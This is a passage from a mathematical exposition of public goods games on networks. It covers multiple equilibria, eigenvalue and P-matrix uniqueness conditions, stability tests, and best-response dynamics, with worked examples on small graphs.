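| Equilibrium | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Exists for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
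| All active | 1/(1 + δ − δ²) | (1 − δ)/(1 + δ − δ²) | (1 − δ)/(1 + δ − δ²) | 1/(1 + δ − δ²) | every δ below 1 |
| Player 2 inactive | 1 | 0 | 1/(1 + δ) | 1/(1 + δ) | δ above 0.618 |
| Player 3 inactive | 1/(1 + δ) | 1/(1 + δ) | 0 | 1 | δ above 0.618 |

The value 0.618 comes from player 2's decision to play zero. Player 2's neighbours play 1 and 1/(1 + δ), so player 2 plays zero if δ(1 + 1/(1 + δ)) is at least 1. This simplifies to δ² + δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.618, which is also the threshold of the eigenvalue test. At δ = 0.5, player 2 would want to play 0.17, and only the equilibrium where everyone is active remains.

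### The complete bipartite network

The six-player complete bipartite network has 63 possible sets of active players, but symmetry leaves only three to check. The three players on each side have the same neighbours and the same target, so they have the same best reply and are either all active or all inactive.

At δ = 0.4, the familiar equilibrium has all six players active, each playing 0.4545. If only one side is active, its members play 1 each. The players on the other side then face 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which exceeds their target, so they play zero. Either side can be the active one, so there are three equilibria in total. At δ = 0.3, the players on the inactive side would face only 0.9, so they would want to become active too.

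### Narrowing the search

In less symmetric networks, an analyst can rule out many sets of active players before solving any equations. The 2011 working paper by Bramoullé and colleagues suggests computing a lower limit on each player's action. No player exceeds their target, so each player's action in any equilibrium is at least their best reply to everyone else playing their target. On the line at δ = 0.7, this limit is 0.3 for each end player and 0 for each middle player, so both end players are active in every equilibrium and only four of the 15 sets remain. Repeating the calculation with the new limits can narrow the range further.

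Counting active neighbours is another way to check each set. *On Independent Cliques and Linear Complementarity Problems* (Chadha and Kulkarni, 2018) shows that, with equal targets, a player outside the active set needs at least 1/δ active neighbours, which means at least two when δ = 0.7. The set {1, 4} fails because players 2 and 3 each have only one active neighbour. The three remaining sets are the equilibria.

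### All-or-nothing equilibria at δ = 1

When a neighbour's action is a perfect substitute for one's own, some equilibria can be found without solving equations. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) show in *Public goods in networks* that every network then has an equilibrium in which some players contribute fully and the others free ride. The contributors form a maximal independent set, meaning that no two of them are linked and every other player is linked to at least one of them.

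Suppose all targets are 1, the members of a maximal independent set play 1, and everyone else plays zero. Each member's neighbours all play zero, so playing 1 is a best reply. Each outsider has at least one neighbour who plays 1, which meets the outsider's whole target, so playing zero is a best reply. Conversely, the contributors in any all-or-nothing equilibrium must form a maximal independent set, because two linked players would not both contribute fully and a player with no contributing neighbour would not play zero.

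We can find one of these equilibria quickly by going through the players in any order and letting each one contribute unless a neighbour already does. Starting with a different player can produce a different equilibrium, and every connected network with at least two players has more than one such equilibrium.

The prism has six such equilibria at δ = 1, each with one contributor from each triangle. It also has an equilibrium in which everyone plays 0.25. If a connected network of three or more players includes someone with only one neighbour, it has no equilibrium at δ = 1 in which everyone is active. That player and the neighbour would together provide exactly 1, and contributions from the other players linked to the neighbour would then bring the neighbour's total above 1.

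Total contributions can differ widely between equilibria. Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *A linear complementarity based characterization of the weighted independence number*, prove that the highest total equals the size of the largest independent set. The working paper by Bramoullé and colleagues contains a short proof. For any maximal independent set of the active players in an equilibrium, each member's action and those of its active neighbours add up to 1. Together these groups include every active player, so the total cannot exceed the number of members.

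The equilibrium with the lowest total is not always all-or-nothing. In a ring of eight players, the lowest total is 8/3, with everyone playing 1/3. The maximal independent sets in this ring have three or four members, so the all-or-nothing equilibria have totals of 3 or 4. Pandit and Kulkarni show that in networks without cycles, at least one all-or-nothing equilibrium always has the lowest total.

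A higher total contribution can leave the players worse off overall. In the four-player star, suppose each player gets a benefit of 2 ln(1 + y) from the y units that it and its neighbours contribute, and pays 1 for each unit it contributes itself. If the centre contributes one unit, everyone benefits from it at a total cost of 1, and payoffs sum to 4.55. If the three leaves each contribute one unit instead, the total cost rises to 3, but only the centre benefits from more than one unit, and payoffs sum to 3.93. Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, show that the ranking of equilibria by welfare depends on how quickly the benefit levels off. If units beyond the target are worth almost nothing, the equilibria with the lowest total cost have the highest welfare.

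### What changes when δ is below 1

When δ is below 1, an outsider whose only contributing neighbour plays 1 still wants to play 1 − δ. An all-or-nothing equilibrium therefore requires every outsider to have at least 1/δ neighbours in the independent set, which means at least two when δ is between 0.5 and 1, and at least three when it is between 1/3 and 0.5.

The complete bipartite network meets this requirement down to δ = 1/3, because each outsider has three contributing neighbours. On the four-player line, no independent set meets it for any δ below 1. Suppose players 1 and 3 contribute fully and δ falls from 1 to 0.99. Player 4 then contributes 0.01, so player 3 contributes slightly less, and player 4 responds by contributing slightly more. These adjustments continue until players 3 and 4 each contribute about 0.5025, compared with 1 and 0 originally.

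Chadha and Kulkarni describe how separate cliques replace the independent sets. Two cliques are separate if no link joins a member of one to a member of the other. When δ is close enough to 1 and targets are equal, the highest total comes from an equilibrium whose active players form separate cliques, and the number of cliques equals the number of players in the largest independent set. Each member of a clique of m players plays 1/(1 + (m − 1)δ), so a clique's total is 1 if it has only one member and slightly more than 1 if it is larger.

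In the prism at δ = 0.8, for example, players 1 and 2 can play 0.56 each and player 4 can play 1, for a total of 2.11. The result holds from the larger of two values up to δ = 1:

[ω − 3 + √((ω − 3)² + 4(ω − 1))] / (2(ω − 1)) and 1 − ω/(α(ω − 1))

Here ω is the size of the largest clique and α is the size of the largest independent set. The range starts at 0.618 for the four-player line and at 0.707 for the prism. For a triangle-free network whose largest independent set has ten members, it starts at 0.8. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* adds that, above 0.618, the active players in every stable equilibrium form separate cliques.

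If the network has only one largest independent set, the all-or-nothing equilibrium on that set exists throughout this range and has the highest total. Each outsider then has at least two neighbours in the set, because an outsider with only one could replace that neighbour to form another independent set of the same size.

### How long the search takes

The number of sets doubles with each additional player. A computer can easily check the sets for 20 players, which number about a million, but 40 players have about a trillion. Bramoullé and colleagues' working paper includes a 20-player network in which each pair had a 75 per cent chance of a link. This network has one equilibrium at δ = 0.15, three at δ = 0.35 and 31 at δ = 0.55.

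Even if P equals NP, no algorithm can find every equilibrium in less than exponential time on every network, because the list of equilibria can itself be exponentially long. For example, suppose ten copies of the six-player complete bipartite network are joined by one added player who is linked to all sixty others. At δ = 0.4, the added player always faces far more than their target and so plays zero. Each copy can then be in any of its three equilibria, whatever the other copies do. This 61-player network therefore has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 equilibria, and each further copy triples the number.

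The difficulty of finding a single equilibrium depends on which one the analyst wants. At δ = 1, it is easy to find some all-or-nothing equilibrium, but finding one with the highest total is NP-hard, because that total is the size of the largest independent set. Pandit and Kulkarni note that even approximating this total is hard. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an equilibrium whose total is within a factor of n^0.99 of the highest in every network of n players.

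The same problem is hard when δ is just below 1. Chadha and Kulkarni's result implies that the highest total is then only slightly above the size of the largest independent set, so rounding it down would give that size.

Some special cases are easy. Polynomial-time algorithms can find the largest independent set in perfect graphs, including every bipartite network. In a regular network at δ = 1, the equilibrium in which everyone plays the same amount has the lowest total.

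An analyst who needs any one equilibrium can let players revise one at a time, as in a game that passes the test, but play can take a long time to settle. One reason, shown by the simulations in *Convergence rates*, is that a player who has been inactive for many rounds can become active and set off further adjustment.

### Exactly at the threshold

When δ|λ_min(G)| equals 1, the matrix I + δG has no inverse, so the linear equations for the set of all players have either no solution or infinitely many. If there are infinitely many, the analyst has to find all of them and keep those with no negative actions.

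The prism reaches its threshold at δ = 0.5. One equilibrium has everyone playing 0.4, and another has players 1 to 6 playing 0.8, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0. Every weighted average of the two is also an equilibrium. The eigenvalue −2 occurs twice in the prism, so its equilibria fill a two-dimensional region. The players' actions sum to 2.4 in every equilibrium.

The potential function explains why the total does not change. In any equilibrium of a game of substitutes, whatever the value of δ,

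φ(x) = ½ Σ_i x̄_i x_i

because (I + δG)x equals the target for every active player, and inactive players add nothing to the sum. At the threshold φ is concave, though not strictly, so every equilibrium is a highest point of φ and all of them have the same value. With equal targets, they must also have the same total. Bramoullé and colleagues add that, as δ rises towards the threshold, the unique equilibrium approaches one of the equilibria in this set.

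With unequal targets, only the total weighted by the targets stays constant across the equilibria. In the four-player star at δ = 1/√3, give the centre a target of √3 and each leaf a target of 1. In equilibrium, the centre can play any amount c from 0 to √3, and each leaf plays 1 − c/√3. The weighted total is always 3, but the plain total falls from 3 to 1.73 as c rises. If all targets are 1 instead, the linear equations have no solution.

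Continua of equilibria can also exist above the threshold, when I + δG_A is not invertible for some smaller set A. On the four-player line at δ = 1, player 1 can play 1 while players 3 and 4 divide one unit between them in any proportion. The mirror image gives a second family of equilibria. The two families meet where both end players contribute fully, but their union is not convex, unlike the set of equilibria at the threshold.

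### Adding links or raising δ

Under substitutes, a new link gives the two players it connects a reason to do less, which gives their other neighbours a reason to do more. With several equilibria, it is also unclear which ones to compare before and after the change. Bramoullé and colleagues compare the equilibria with the highest total and show that, if all targets are equal, adding links or raising δ never increases that total.

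The proof uses the formula for φ in equilibrium. When targets are equal, the equilibrium with the highest total also maximizes φ. Adding a link or raising δ either lowers φ or leaves it unchanged at every list of actions, so the maximum of φ cannot rise. The highest equilibrium total therefore cannot rise either.

On the four-player line, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces the highest equilibrium total from 2.4 to 2.18. Player 2 drops to 0, but player 1 rises from 0.8 to 1 and player 3 from 0.4 to 0.59. Linking the two end players while δ stays at 0.7 reduces the highest total again, to 2. In one of the equilibria with that total, players 1 and 3 both play 1.

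The highest total does not always fall. It stays the same when a new link joins two players who are inactive in the best equilibrium. It also stays the same when δ rises if the best equilibrium is all-or-nothing, because no two active players are linked.

Adding a link can, however, raise the lowest total. In two separate four-player stars at δ = 1, the lowest total is 2, with only the two centres contributing. If a link joins the centres, they can no longer both contribute fully. The lowest total rises to 4, with one centre and the other star's three leaves contributing, while the highest total stays at 6. An increase in observed activity after a new link is therefore compatible with substitutes, as long as play did not start at the highest total.

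The result requires equal targets. In the star with a target of 3.4 for the centre and 1.8 for each leaf, the only equilibrium at δ = 0.5 has the centre at 2.8 and each leaf at 0.4, a total of 4. At δ = 0.8, the equilibrium with only the leaves active has a total of 5.4, so the highest total rises with δ. The highest weighted total, Σ x̄_i x_i, falls from 11.68 to 11.56, as the general version of the result implies.

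The direction of each player's response is predictable when a connected network is bipartite, the game passes the eigenvalue test, and everyone is active. Raising one player's target then increases every action on that player's side and reduces every action on the other side. On the four-player line at δ = 0.5, raising player 1's target by 0.1 changes the four actions by 0.16, −0.12, 0.08 and −0.04. In a network that is not bipartite, some pairs of players are connected by paths of both odd and even length, whose effects have opposite signs.

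## Checking whether an equilibrium is stable

The complete bipartite network has three equilibria at δ = 0.4, but the one where all six players are active is unstable. If players on one side do slightly more than their equilibrium amount of 0.4545, the other side does less, which encourages the first side to do still more, until only the first side is active. The two equilibria with only one side active are stable under small disturbances. A version of the smallest-eigenvalue test, applied only to the links among active players, distinguishes the stable equilibria from the unstable one.

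### Adjustment raises the potential

Suppose every player moves steadily towards their best reply, at a speed equal to the distance still to go:

dx_i/dt = f_i(x) − x_i

where f_i(x) is player i's best reply to the list of actions x. If the others stood still, player i would close about 63 per cent of the gap in one unit of time. Actions stop changing only when everyone plays a best reply, which means at a Nash equilibrium. Bramoullé and colleagues count an equilibrium as stable if, after any small enough disturbance, this process stays close to the equilibrium and returns to it.

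The potential function φ rises along the way. Its rate of change is

dφ/dt = Σ_i (∂φ/∂x_i)(f_i(x) − x_i)

If player i's best reply is positive, ∂φ/∂x_i equals f_i(x) − x_i, so i's term is the square of i's speed. If the best reply is zero, i's action falls at speed x_i and ∂φ/∂x_i is at most −x_i, so i's term is at least x_i², the square of i's speed. φ therefore rises as long as any player's action is changing.

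So the stable equilibria are the strict local maxima of φ, the points where φ is higher than anywhere else nearby. Play that starts close to a strict maximum can only increase φ, and it returns to the maximum. If an equilibrium is not a local maximum, some points arbitrarily close to it have a higher φ, and play that starts there cannot return because φ would have to fall. If an equilibrium is a local maximum but not a strict one, nearby points with the same φ are also equilibria, and if a disturbance moves play to one of them, it stays there.

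### The test

An inactive player is strictly inactive if the neighbours do more than enough to keep that player at zero, so that δ Σ_j g_ij x_j exceeds the target x̄_i. A small disturbance does not change this player's best reply. Suppose that all inactive players are strictly inactive, and let G_A be the network of links among the active players. On a symmetric network with strategic substitutes, the equilibrium is stable if and only if

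δ|λ_min(G_A)| < 1

To see why, change the active players' actions by a small list ε. The derivatives of φ with respect to their actions are zero at the equilibrium, so only the curvature matters:

φ(x + ε) = φ(x) − ½εᵀ(I + δG_A)ε

This is below φ(x) for every nonzero ε exactly when 1 + δλ_min(G_A), the smallest eigenvalue of I + δG_A, is positive. Raising a strictly inactive player's action also lowers φ.

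For the complete bipartite network at δ = 0.4, the test gives the following results.

| Active players | λ_min(G_A) | δ\|λ_min(G_A)\| | Pressure on each inactive player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | −3 | 1.2 | – | unstable |
| Either side alone | 0 | 0 | 1.2, above the target of 1 | stable |

The eigenvalues also give the speed of adjustment. While the same players remain active, a disturbance along an eigenvector of G_A with eigenvalue λ changes in proportion to e^(−(1+δλ)t). In the bipartite network, a gap between the two sides grows at a rate of 0.2 and becomes a hundred times larger in 23 units of time. The side that started with the higher total ends up with all the activity. In the prism at the same δ, the slowest-decaying disturbance shrinks at a rate of 0.2 and falls to a hundredth of its size in 23 units of time.

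Bramoullé and colleagues explain the difference between the bipartite network and the prism by tracing how neighbours respond when player 1 increases effort. In the bipartite network, player 1's neighbours are not linked to one another, so each cuts back by the full amount. In the prism, two of player 1's neighbours are linked to each other and share the adjustment.

### Players on the verge of acting

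The test can give the wrong answer when neighbours do just enough to keep someone inactive. In the four-player star, let δ be 0.8 and give the centre a target of 2.4 and each leaf a target of 1. In one equilibrium, each leaf plays 1 and the centre plays 0. The leaves have no links to one another, so this equilibrium passes the eigenvalue test. But the leaves reduce the centre's best reply by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which is exactly its target. If the centre's action rises to 0.01, each leaf's best reply falls to 0.992, and the centre's best reply to that is 0.0192. The disturbance grows until the centre plays 2.4 and the leaves play 0.

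In such cases, Bramoullé and colleagues add the players on the verge to the active ones and check whether φ falls after every small change that does not lower the added players' actions. With equal targets, this check is rarely necessary, because a player can be exactly on the verge at only finitely many values of δ.

### Consequences of the test

If a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is stable. The highest point of φ is always an equilibrium, so a sole equilibrium must be a strict maximum of φ. It is stable even when the whole network fails the smallest-eigenvalue test. For example, the four-player star with equal targets fails the test from δ = 0.577, but up to δ = 1 it has only one equilibrium, in which only the leaves are active, and they are not linked to each other.

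When δ|λ_min(G)| exceeds 1 for the whole network, every stable equilibrium has at least one inactive player, because if everyone were active, G_A would be G and the equilibrium would fail the test. Bramoullé and colleagues point out that modellers who look only at symmetric equilibria, in which identical players act alike, may find an unstable equilibrium and miss stable asymmetric ones.

A third result identifies some unstable equilibria without computing an eigenvalue. If an equilibrium is stable, no other equilibrium has an active set contained in its active set. This is because φ is strictly concave when only the players in the stable equilibrium's active set can act, so the game among those players has just one equilibrium. On the four-player line at δ = 0.7, the equilibrium in which everyone is active is therefore unstable, because there is another with only players 1, 3 and 4 active.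 That second equilibrium is stable. The only link between active players joins 3 and 4, and its lowest eigenvalue has magnitude 1, so the eigenvalue condition holds because 0.7 × 1 is below 1. Player 2 stays inactive because the neighbors' actions, multiplied by δ, sum to 1.11, which is above 1.

The test also explains why, above δ = 0.618, the active players in every stable equilibrium form separate cliques. The four-player line has a smallest eigenvalue of −1.618, and the ring of four and the star with three leaves have lower ones, so no group of active players in a stable equilibrium can contain any of these patterns. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* shows that the only connected networks without them are cliques and pairs of overlapping cliques. An overlapping pair has no equilibrium with everyone active when δ is between ½ and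 1.

Often more than one equilibrium is stable. In the star with targets of 3.4 and 1.8 at δ = 0.8, the equilibrium with all four players active is unstable, but the one in which the central household pays and the one in which its neighbours pay are both stable. The 61-player network formed by joining ten copies of the six-player complete bipartite network through one added player has 59,049 equilibria at δ = 0.4, of which 2¹⁰ = 1,024 are stable.

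Whether a stable equilibrium exists above the threshold also depends on the limits on actions. Bramoullé and Kranton consider players who can choose any real number, including negative ones. The linear equations then have a single solution for almost every δ, but above the threshold that solution is unstable and there is no other equilibrium. In the bipartite network at δ = 0.4, one side's actions would rise and the other's would fall without limit.

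For complements with a cap, the stability condition is δλ_max(G_A) < 1, where A now contains only the players strictly between zero and the cap. In the prism at δ = 0.4, with a cap of 5 and targets of −0.5, there are equilibria in which everyone plays 0, everyone plays 2.5, or everyone plays 5. The middle equilibrium is unstable because δλ_max = 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is greater than 1. The other two are stable because the best replies without the limits would be −0.5 and 5.5, so a small disturbance does not move anyone away from the floor or the cap.

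### When everyone revises at once

Economists often model adjustment in rounds. If all players switch to their best replies at the same time in each round, an equilibrium that is stable in continuous time may be unstable.

| How players revise | Condition for stability under substitutes | Prism at δ = 0.4, equilibrium 0.4545 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | δ\|λ_min(G_A)\| < 1 | 0.8, stable |
| One at a time | δ\|λ_min(G_A)\| < 1 | 0.8, stable |
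| All at once | δλ_max(G_A) < 1 | 1.2, unstable |

When players revise their actions simultaneously, each round multiplies a disturbance along an eigenvector of G_A by −δλ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. For the equilibrium to be stable, every multiplier must lie strictly between −1 and 1. Since no eigenvalue exceeds the largest one in absolute value, this condition reduces to δλ_max(G_A) < 1.

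In the prism at δ = 0.4 with targets of 1, if everyone deviates from equilibrium by the same amount, each round multiplies the deviation by −1.2. Play that starts close to equilibrium ends up alternating between 0 and 1 forever, just as it does when it starts at zero. For example, if everyone plays 0.4645 instead of the equilibrium 0.4545, the deviation of 0.01 becomes −0.012 after one round and 0.0144 after two. After 20 rounds everyone plays 0.84, and in the next round everyone drops to 0.

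Cournot firms with identical products fail the same condition when there are three or more. With three, a disturbance common to all firms keeps its size and changes sign every round. With four, it grows by half each round. Parise and Ozdaglar use a game with the same best replies as four such firms to show that play can fail to converge when everyone revises at once, even if the potential is strictly concave.

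These cycles require players to overshoot. Suppose everyone moves only a fraction τ of the way to their best reply in each round. The multiplier then becomes

1 − τ(1 + δλ)

An equilibrium that is stable in continuous time is also stable in rounds if τ is below 2/(1 + δλ_max(G_A)). In the prism this limit is 2/2.2 = 0.91. With half-steps, each round shrinks a common disturbance to 10% of its size and reverses its sign, but shrinks the most persistent seesaw only to 90%. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, similarly find that processes in rounds agree with continuous adjustment if players move one at a time or change their actions smoothly, but may disagree if all players make large changes at the same time.

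Parise and Ozdaglar show that when the whole network passes the contraction test, δλ_max(G) < 1, play converges to the equilibrium from any starting point under all three kinds of revision. They add that play in rounds still converges with random timing and delays. For pure complements without a cap, the same condition guarantees an equilibrium, so the choice of revision process matters much less than for substitutes.

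### One player at a time

When players take turns, each revision raises φ by at least half the square of the change in action. Since φ cannot rise without limit, the changes must shrink to zero. If every player keeps getting turns and the number of equilibria is finite, play settles at one of them. This argument requires a potential function. Without one, turn-taking can cycle, as on some directed networks.

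If the players in the prism at δ = 0.4 revise in the order 1 to 6, starting from zero, their actions lie between 0.24 and 0.70 after two rounds and between 0.40 and 0.52 after five. The overshooting disappears because player 2 sees player 1's new action before choosing.

*Convergence rates*, published in 2026, studies a version in which chance picks the next player, with equal probability for all n. An equilibrium whose inactive players are strictly inactive is stable under this process exactly when it passes the test for continuous adjustment. The paper also gives a speed. Once play is close to the equilibrium and the inactive players have returned to zero, each revision multiplies the expected shortfall of φ from its maximum by at most

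1 − (1 + δλ_min(G_A))/n

In the prism at δ = 0.4, this factor is 1 − 0.2/6 = 0.967, so about 136 revisions, or 23 per player, are enough to cut the expected shortfall to a hundredth of its initial value. At δ = 0.49, close to the threshold of 0.5, it can take about 1,380 revisions. The paper's theorem states the same rate for the distance from equilibrium, but its proof establishes the rate only for the shortfall in φ. The shortfall grows with the square of the distance, so cutting it to a hundredth cuts the distance only to about a tenth.

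Play can converge at different speeds on two networks with the same eigenvalues. A star with four leaves has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four plus one isolated player: 2, 0, 0, 0 and −2. In simulations with equal targets, convergence on the ring slows sharply near δ = 0.5, where the equilibrium with everyone active is about to lose its stability. Convergence on the star does not slow there, because the centre is inactive from δ = 0.25 and the leaves are not linked to each other.

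The rate also applies only near the equilibrium, and play can take a long time to get there. For example, suppose five players in a line start from zero with δ = 0.99, and players 2 and 4 move first. Both choose 1, so player 3 contributes nothing. The contributions within each outer pair, players 1 and 2 and players 4 and 5, then slowly even out toward 1/1.99, or about 0.503. As they do, δ times the combined contributions of players 2 and 4 falls toward 0.995. Player 3 starts to contribute once this value drops below 1, which happens only after each of the other four players has revised about 260 times. Play then moves to the game's only equilibrium, in which players 1, 3 and 5 contribute fully.

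*Convergence rates* calls this a reshuffle. About 21 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs on the five-player line converged slowly. Linking many such lines can make each reshuffle trigger the next. For any δ between 0.618 and 1, and any length of time, the paper constructs a network that takes at least that long on average to reach its final set of active players.

A simulation that stops when actions barely change can stop at an unstable equilibrium. On the six-player line just above its threshold of 0.555, play leaves the unstable equilibrium so slowly that some runs stop there. Applying the eigenvalue test to the final active set reveals the error.

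### Contributors and free riders at δ = 1

When a neighbour's contribution is a perfect substitute for one's own, an equilibrium fails the test if any two active players are linked, because a single link gives δ|λ_min(G_A)| = 1. If all players also have the same target, only all-or-nothing equilibria can be stable. Bramoullé and Kranton proved in 2007 that, when players revise simultaneously, an equilibrium is stable exactly when it is all-or-nothing and every non-contributor is linked to at least two contributors.

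When every non-contributor has two contributing neighbours, each receives 2 units but wants only 1, so all non-contributors are strictly inactive. After a small disturbance, they return to zero in the next round, and the contributors return to 1 in the round after that. A non-contributor with only one contributing neighbour would start contributing if that neighbour gave any less than 1. For example, suppose a linked pair plays (1, 0) and the contributor drops to 0.98. Under continuous adjustment, the pair settles at (0.99, 0.01) and does not return to (1, 0). If both revise at once, they alternate between (0.98, 0) and (1, 0.02).

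In the four-player star, the equilibrium with three contributing leaves is stable, while the one with a contributing centre is not. If the centre contributes only 0.99, each leaf wants to contribute 0.01, and the centre then reduces its contribution to 0.97 because the leaves contribute 0.03 in total. In the earlier example with a benefit of 2 ln(1 + y), the unstable equilibrium was better for the group.

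The prism has no stable equilibrium at δ = 1. Each of its all-or-nothing equilibria has two contributors with six links in total, but stability would require eight, two for each of the four non-contributors.

### Continua of equilibria

No single point in a continuum of equilibria can be stable, because a small disturbance can move play to another equilibrium. The continuum as a whole can still attract play from nearby, and Bervoets and Faure call a set with this property an attractor. They prove that a connected component of the set of equilibria is an attractor exactly when every point in it is a local maximum of φ, though not necessarily a strict one.

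At δ = 1, only the all-or-nothing equilibria need to be checked. Every attractor contains at least one, and a connected set of equilibria is an attractor if and only if all the all-or-nothing equilibria in it are local maxima of φ. The check is that, for each contributor, the neighbours who have no other contributing neighbour are all linked to one another. If two of them are not linked, lowering the contributor's action by 2t and raising each of theirs by t increases φ by t². This happens in the star when the centre contributes.

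The prism passes the check. Suppose players 1 and 5 contribute. Player 3 depends only on player 1, and player 4 depends only on player 5. Players 1 and 3 can therefore divide one unit in any proportion while player 5 contributes fully. These divisions form a segment of equilibria, with players 1 and 5 contributing at one end and players 3 and 5 at the other. This segment and five similar ones join all six all-or-nothing equilibria into a closed loop, which is an attractor even though no point on it is stable. Bervoets and Faure show that every network has an attractor of some kind at δ = 1, because any connected set of equilibria that includes a largest independent set is an attractor.

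Continua of equilibria are common at δ = 1. A network has one whenever two maximal independent sets of the same size differ in a single member, since the two players who differ are linked and can split one unit between them. Bervoets and Faure found that 4 of the 6 connected networks with four players meet this condition, as do 99.5 per cent of the 11.7 million with ten. These figures are lower bounds on the share of networks with continua, because some networks that do not meet the condition, such as the ring of six, also have them.

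Play that approaches a continuum of equilibria might keep drifting along it without settling at one point. Bervoets and Faure (2020), in *Convergence in games with continua of equilibria*, present a technique for deciding whether this can happen and illustrate it with the local public goods game. Two linked players at δ = 1 settle at a single point under continuous adjustment. If both start below 1, their actions change at the same speed, so the difference between them stays constant. Starting from 0.7 and 0.5, they move to 0.6 and 0.4.

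## Directed networks and mixed interactions

The spectral-radius test and the smallest-eigenvalue test are special cases of one condition, which also covers directed networks and games that mix complements with substitutes. Let m_ij be the entry in row i and column j of the interaction matrix M. It is positive if player j discourages player i, negative if j encourages i, and zero if i does not respond to j. Best replies are then

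x_i = max(0, x̄_i − Σ_j m_ij x_j)

For every M, the game has exactly one equilibrium for every list of targets, positive or negative, if and only if I + M is a P-matrix. This is a classical theorem, and Naghizadeh and Liu's P-matrix result for public goods is a special case of it.

### Why the P-matrix condition is exact

The proof uses a second definition of a P-matrix, which Parise and Ozdaglar give in a slightly different form. The matrix A = I + M is a P-matrix if and only if, for every nonzero vector w, w_i(Aw)_i is positive for at least one player i.

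Suppose A is a P-matrix and both x and x′ are equilibria. Let y_i = (Ax)_i − x̄_i, and define y′_i in the same way for x′. In equilibrium, y_i is zero for an active player and zero or positive for an inactive one, so x_i y_i is always zero. Now let w = x − x′. Then Aw = y − y′, and multiplying out gives

w_i(Aw)_i = (x_i − x′_i)(y_i − y′_i) = −x_i y′_i − x′_i y_i

The right-hand side is not positive for any player. Since A is a P-matrix, w must be zero, so the two equilibria are the same.

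If A is not a P-matrix, some nonzero vector w has w_i(Aw)_i ≤ 0 for every player i, and we can use w to construct a game with two equilibria. In the first equilibrium, x, each player i plays max(0, w_i), and in the second, each plays max(0, −w_i). Both are equilibria when the targets are x̄_i = (Ax)_i − max(0, (Aw)_i). For example, if two linked players' actions are substitutes and δ = 2, the vector w = (1, −1) gives Aw = (−1, 1), so both products w_i(Aw)_i are −1. The construction gives both players a target of 1 and produces the equilibria (1, 0) and (0, 1).

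If A is a P-matrix, an equilibrium also exists. When all actions are capped at some L, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the capped game has an equilibrium x. In this equilibrium, x_i(Ax)_i is at most x_i x̄_i for every player, including those at the cap. Because A is a P-matrix, there is also a positive number η, independent of L, such that some player has x_i(Ax)_i of at least η times the square of the largest action. The largest action is therefore at most the largest absolute target divided by η. If L is above this bound, no player is at the cap, so x is also an equilibrium of the uncapped game.

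### How the two eigenvalue tests follow

If A has a real eigenvalue μ ≤ 0 with eigenvector v, then v_i(Av)_i = μv_i² ≤ 0 for every player i, so A is not a P-matrix. For pure complements, one eigenvalue of I − δG is 1 − δρ(G), and for a symmetric M, the smallest eigenvalue of I + M is 1 + λ_min(M). Each must therefore be positive for its matrix to be a P-matrix.

They are also sufficient. For pure complements, if no product w_i(Aw)_i is positive, then |w| ≤ δG|w|. As in the earlier uniqueness proof, this forces w to be zero when δρ(G) is below 1. For a symmetric M, the products add up to wᵀAw, which is positive for every nonzero w when all eigenvalues of A are positive, so at least one product is positive.

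For other matrices, an analyst can compute all 2ⁿ − 1 principal minors, but there are more than a million for 20 players, so it is usually better to try easier checks first.

### First check: change the units

Some asymmetric matrices become symmetric when players' actions are measured in different units, as when one firm reports in euros and another in dollars. If y_i = a_i x_i is player i's action in the new units, the weight m_ij becomes m_ij a_i/a_j. The principal minors and eigenvalues stay the same. So if some choice of units makes M symmetric, all its eigenvalues are real, and the game has a unique equilibrium for every list of targets exactly when λ_min(M) > −1.

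In *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2021) prove that such units exist if and only if M meets two conditions. First, for every pair of players, m_ij and m_ji must have the same sign or both be zero. Second, for every cycle of three or more players, the product of the weights must be the same in both directions. For three players, this means m_12 m_23 m_31 = m_13 m_32 m_21. The entries of the symmetric matrix then have size √(m_ij m_ji) and keep their original signs, so the analyst can compute it without finding the units. They also show that these are the only networks whose best replies come from maximising a single quadratic function.

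Games in which players respond to their neighbours' average action meet both conditions. If player i has k_i neighbours and responds to their average action with strength δ, each neighbour has weight δ/k_i. In either direction around a cycle, the product of the weights includes δ/k_i once for each member i, so the two products are equal. Rescaling gives the symmetric weights δ/√(k_i k_j). Bramoullé and colleagues use the same rescaling for any symmetric network in which players differ in responsiveness, and their results on uniqueness, stability and inactive players still hold.

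When players respond to the average of their neighbours' actions, a game of substitutes with δ below 1 has a unique equilibrium on every network, because the averaging matrix has eigenvalues between −1 and 1. In the four-player star, the limit on δ is 1, compared with 0.577 when the centre responds to the sum of the leaves' actions. In the prism it is 1.5. With targets of 1, everyone playing 1/(1 + δ) is an equilibrium on any network without isolated players, and above the limit there is at least one more. For example, the equilibria in the star at δ = 1.2 include all four players playing about 0.45, the centre playing 1 while the leaves play 0, and the leaves each playing 1 while the centre plays 0.

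### Second check: average the two directions

When no change of units works, the analyst can replace each pair of weights with its average. The products w_i(Aw)_i add up to

wᵀ(I + M)w = wᵀ(I + ½(M + Mᵀ))w

because transposing a matrix does not change this sum. If the smallest eigenvalue of ½(M + Mᵀ) is above −1, the sum is positive for every nonzero w, and I + M is a P-matrix. For substitutes this means δ|λ_min(½(G + Gᵀ))| < 1, which Bramoullé and colleagues derive from a uniqueness theorem that Rosen published in 1965.

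The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it depends on the units in which actions are measured. Parise and Ozdaglar give an example with ten players, all linked to one another, whose actions are substitutes. Nine of them respond to every other player with strength 0.1, and the tenth responds with strength 0.9. The smallest eigenvalue of I + ½(M + Mᵀ) is −0.15, so the game fails the condition. But changing the units makes M symmetric, with weights of 0.1 among the nine and √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 between each of them and the tenth. The smallest eigenvalue of I + M is then 0.42, and the equilibrium is unique. Rosen's theorem allows for weights on the players, which have the same effect as changing the units, so a game that fails the unweighted condition may still satisfy Rosen's.

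### Third check: norms and the spectral radius

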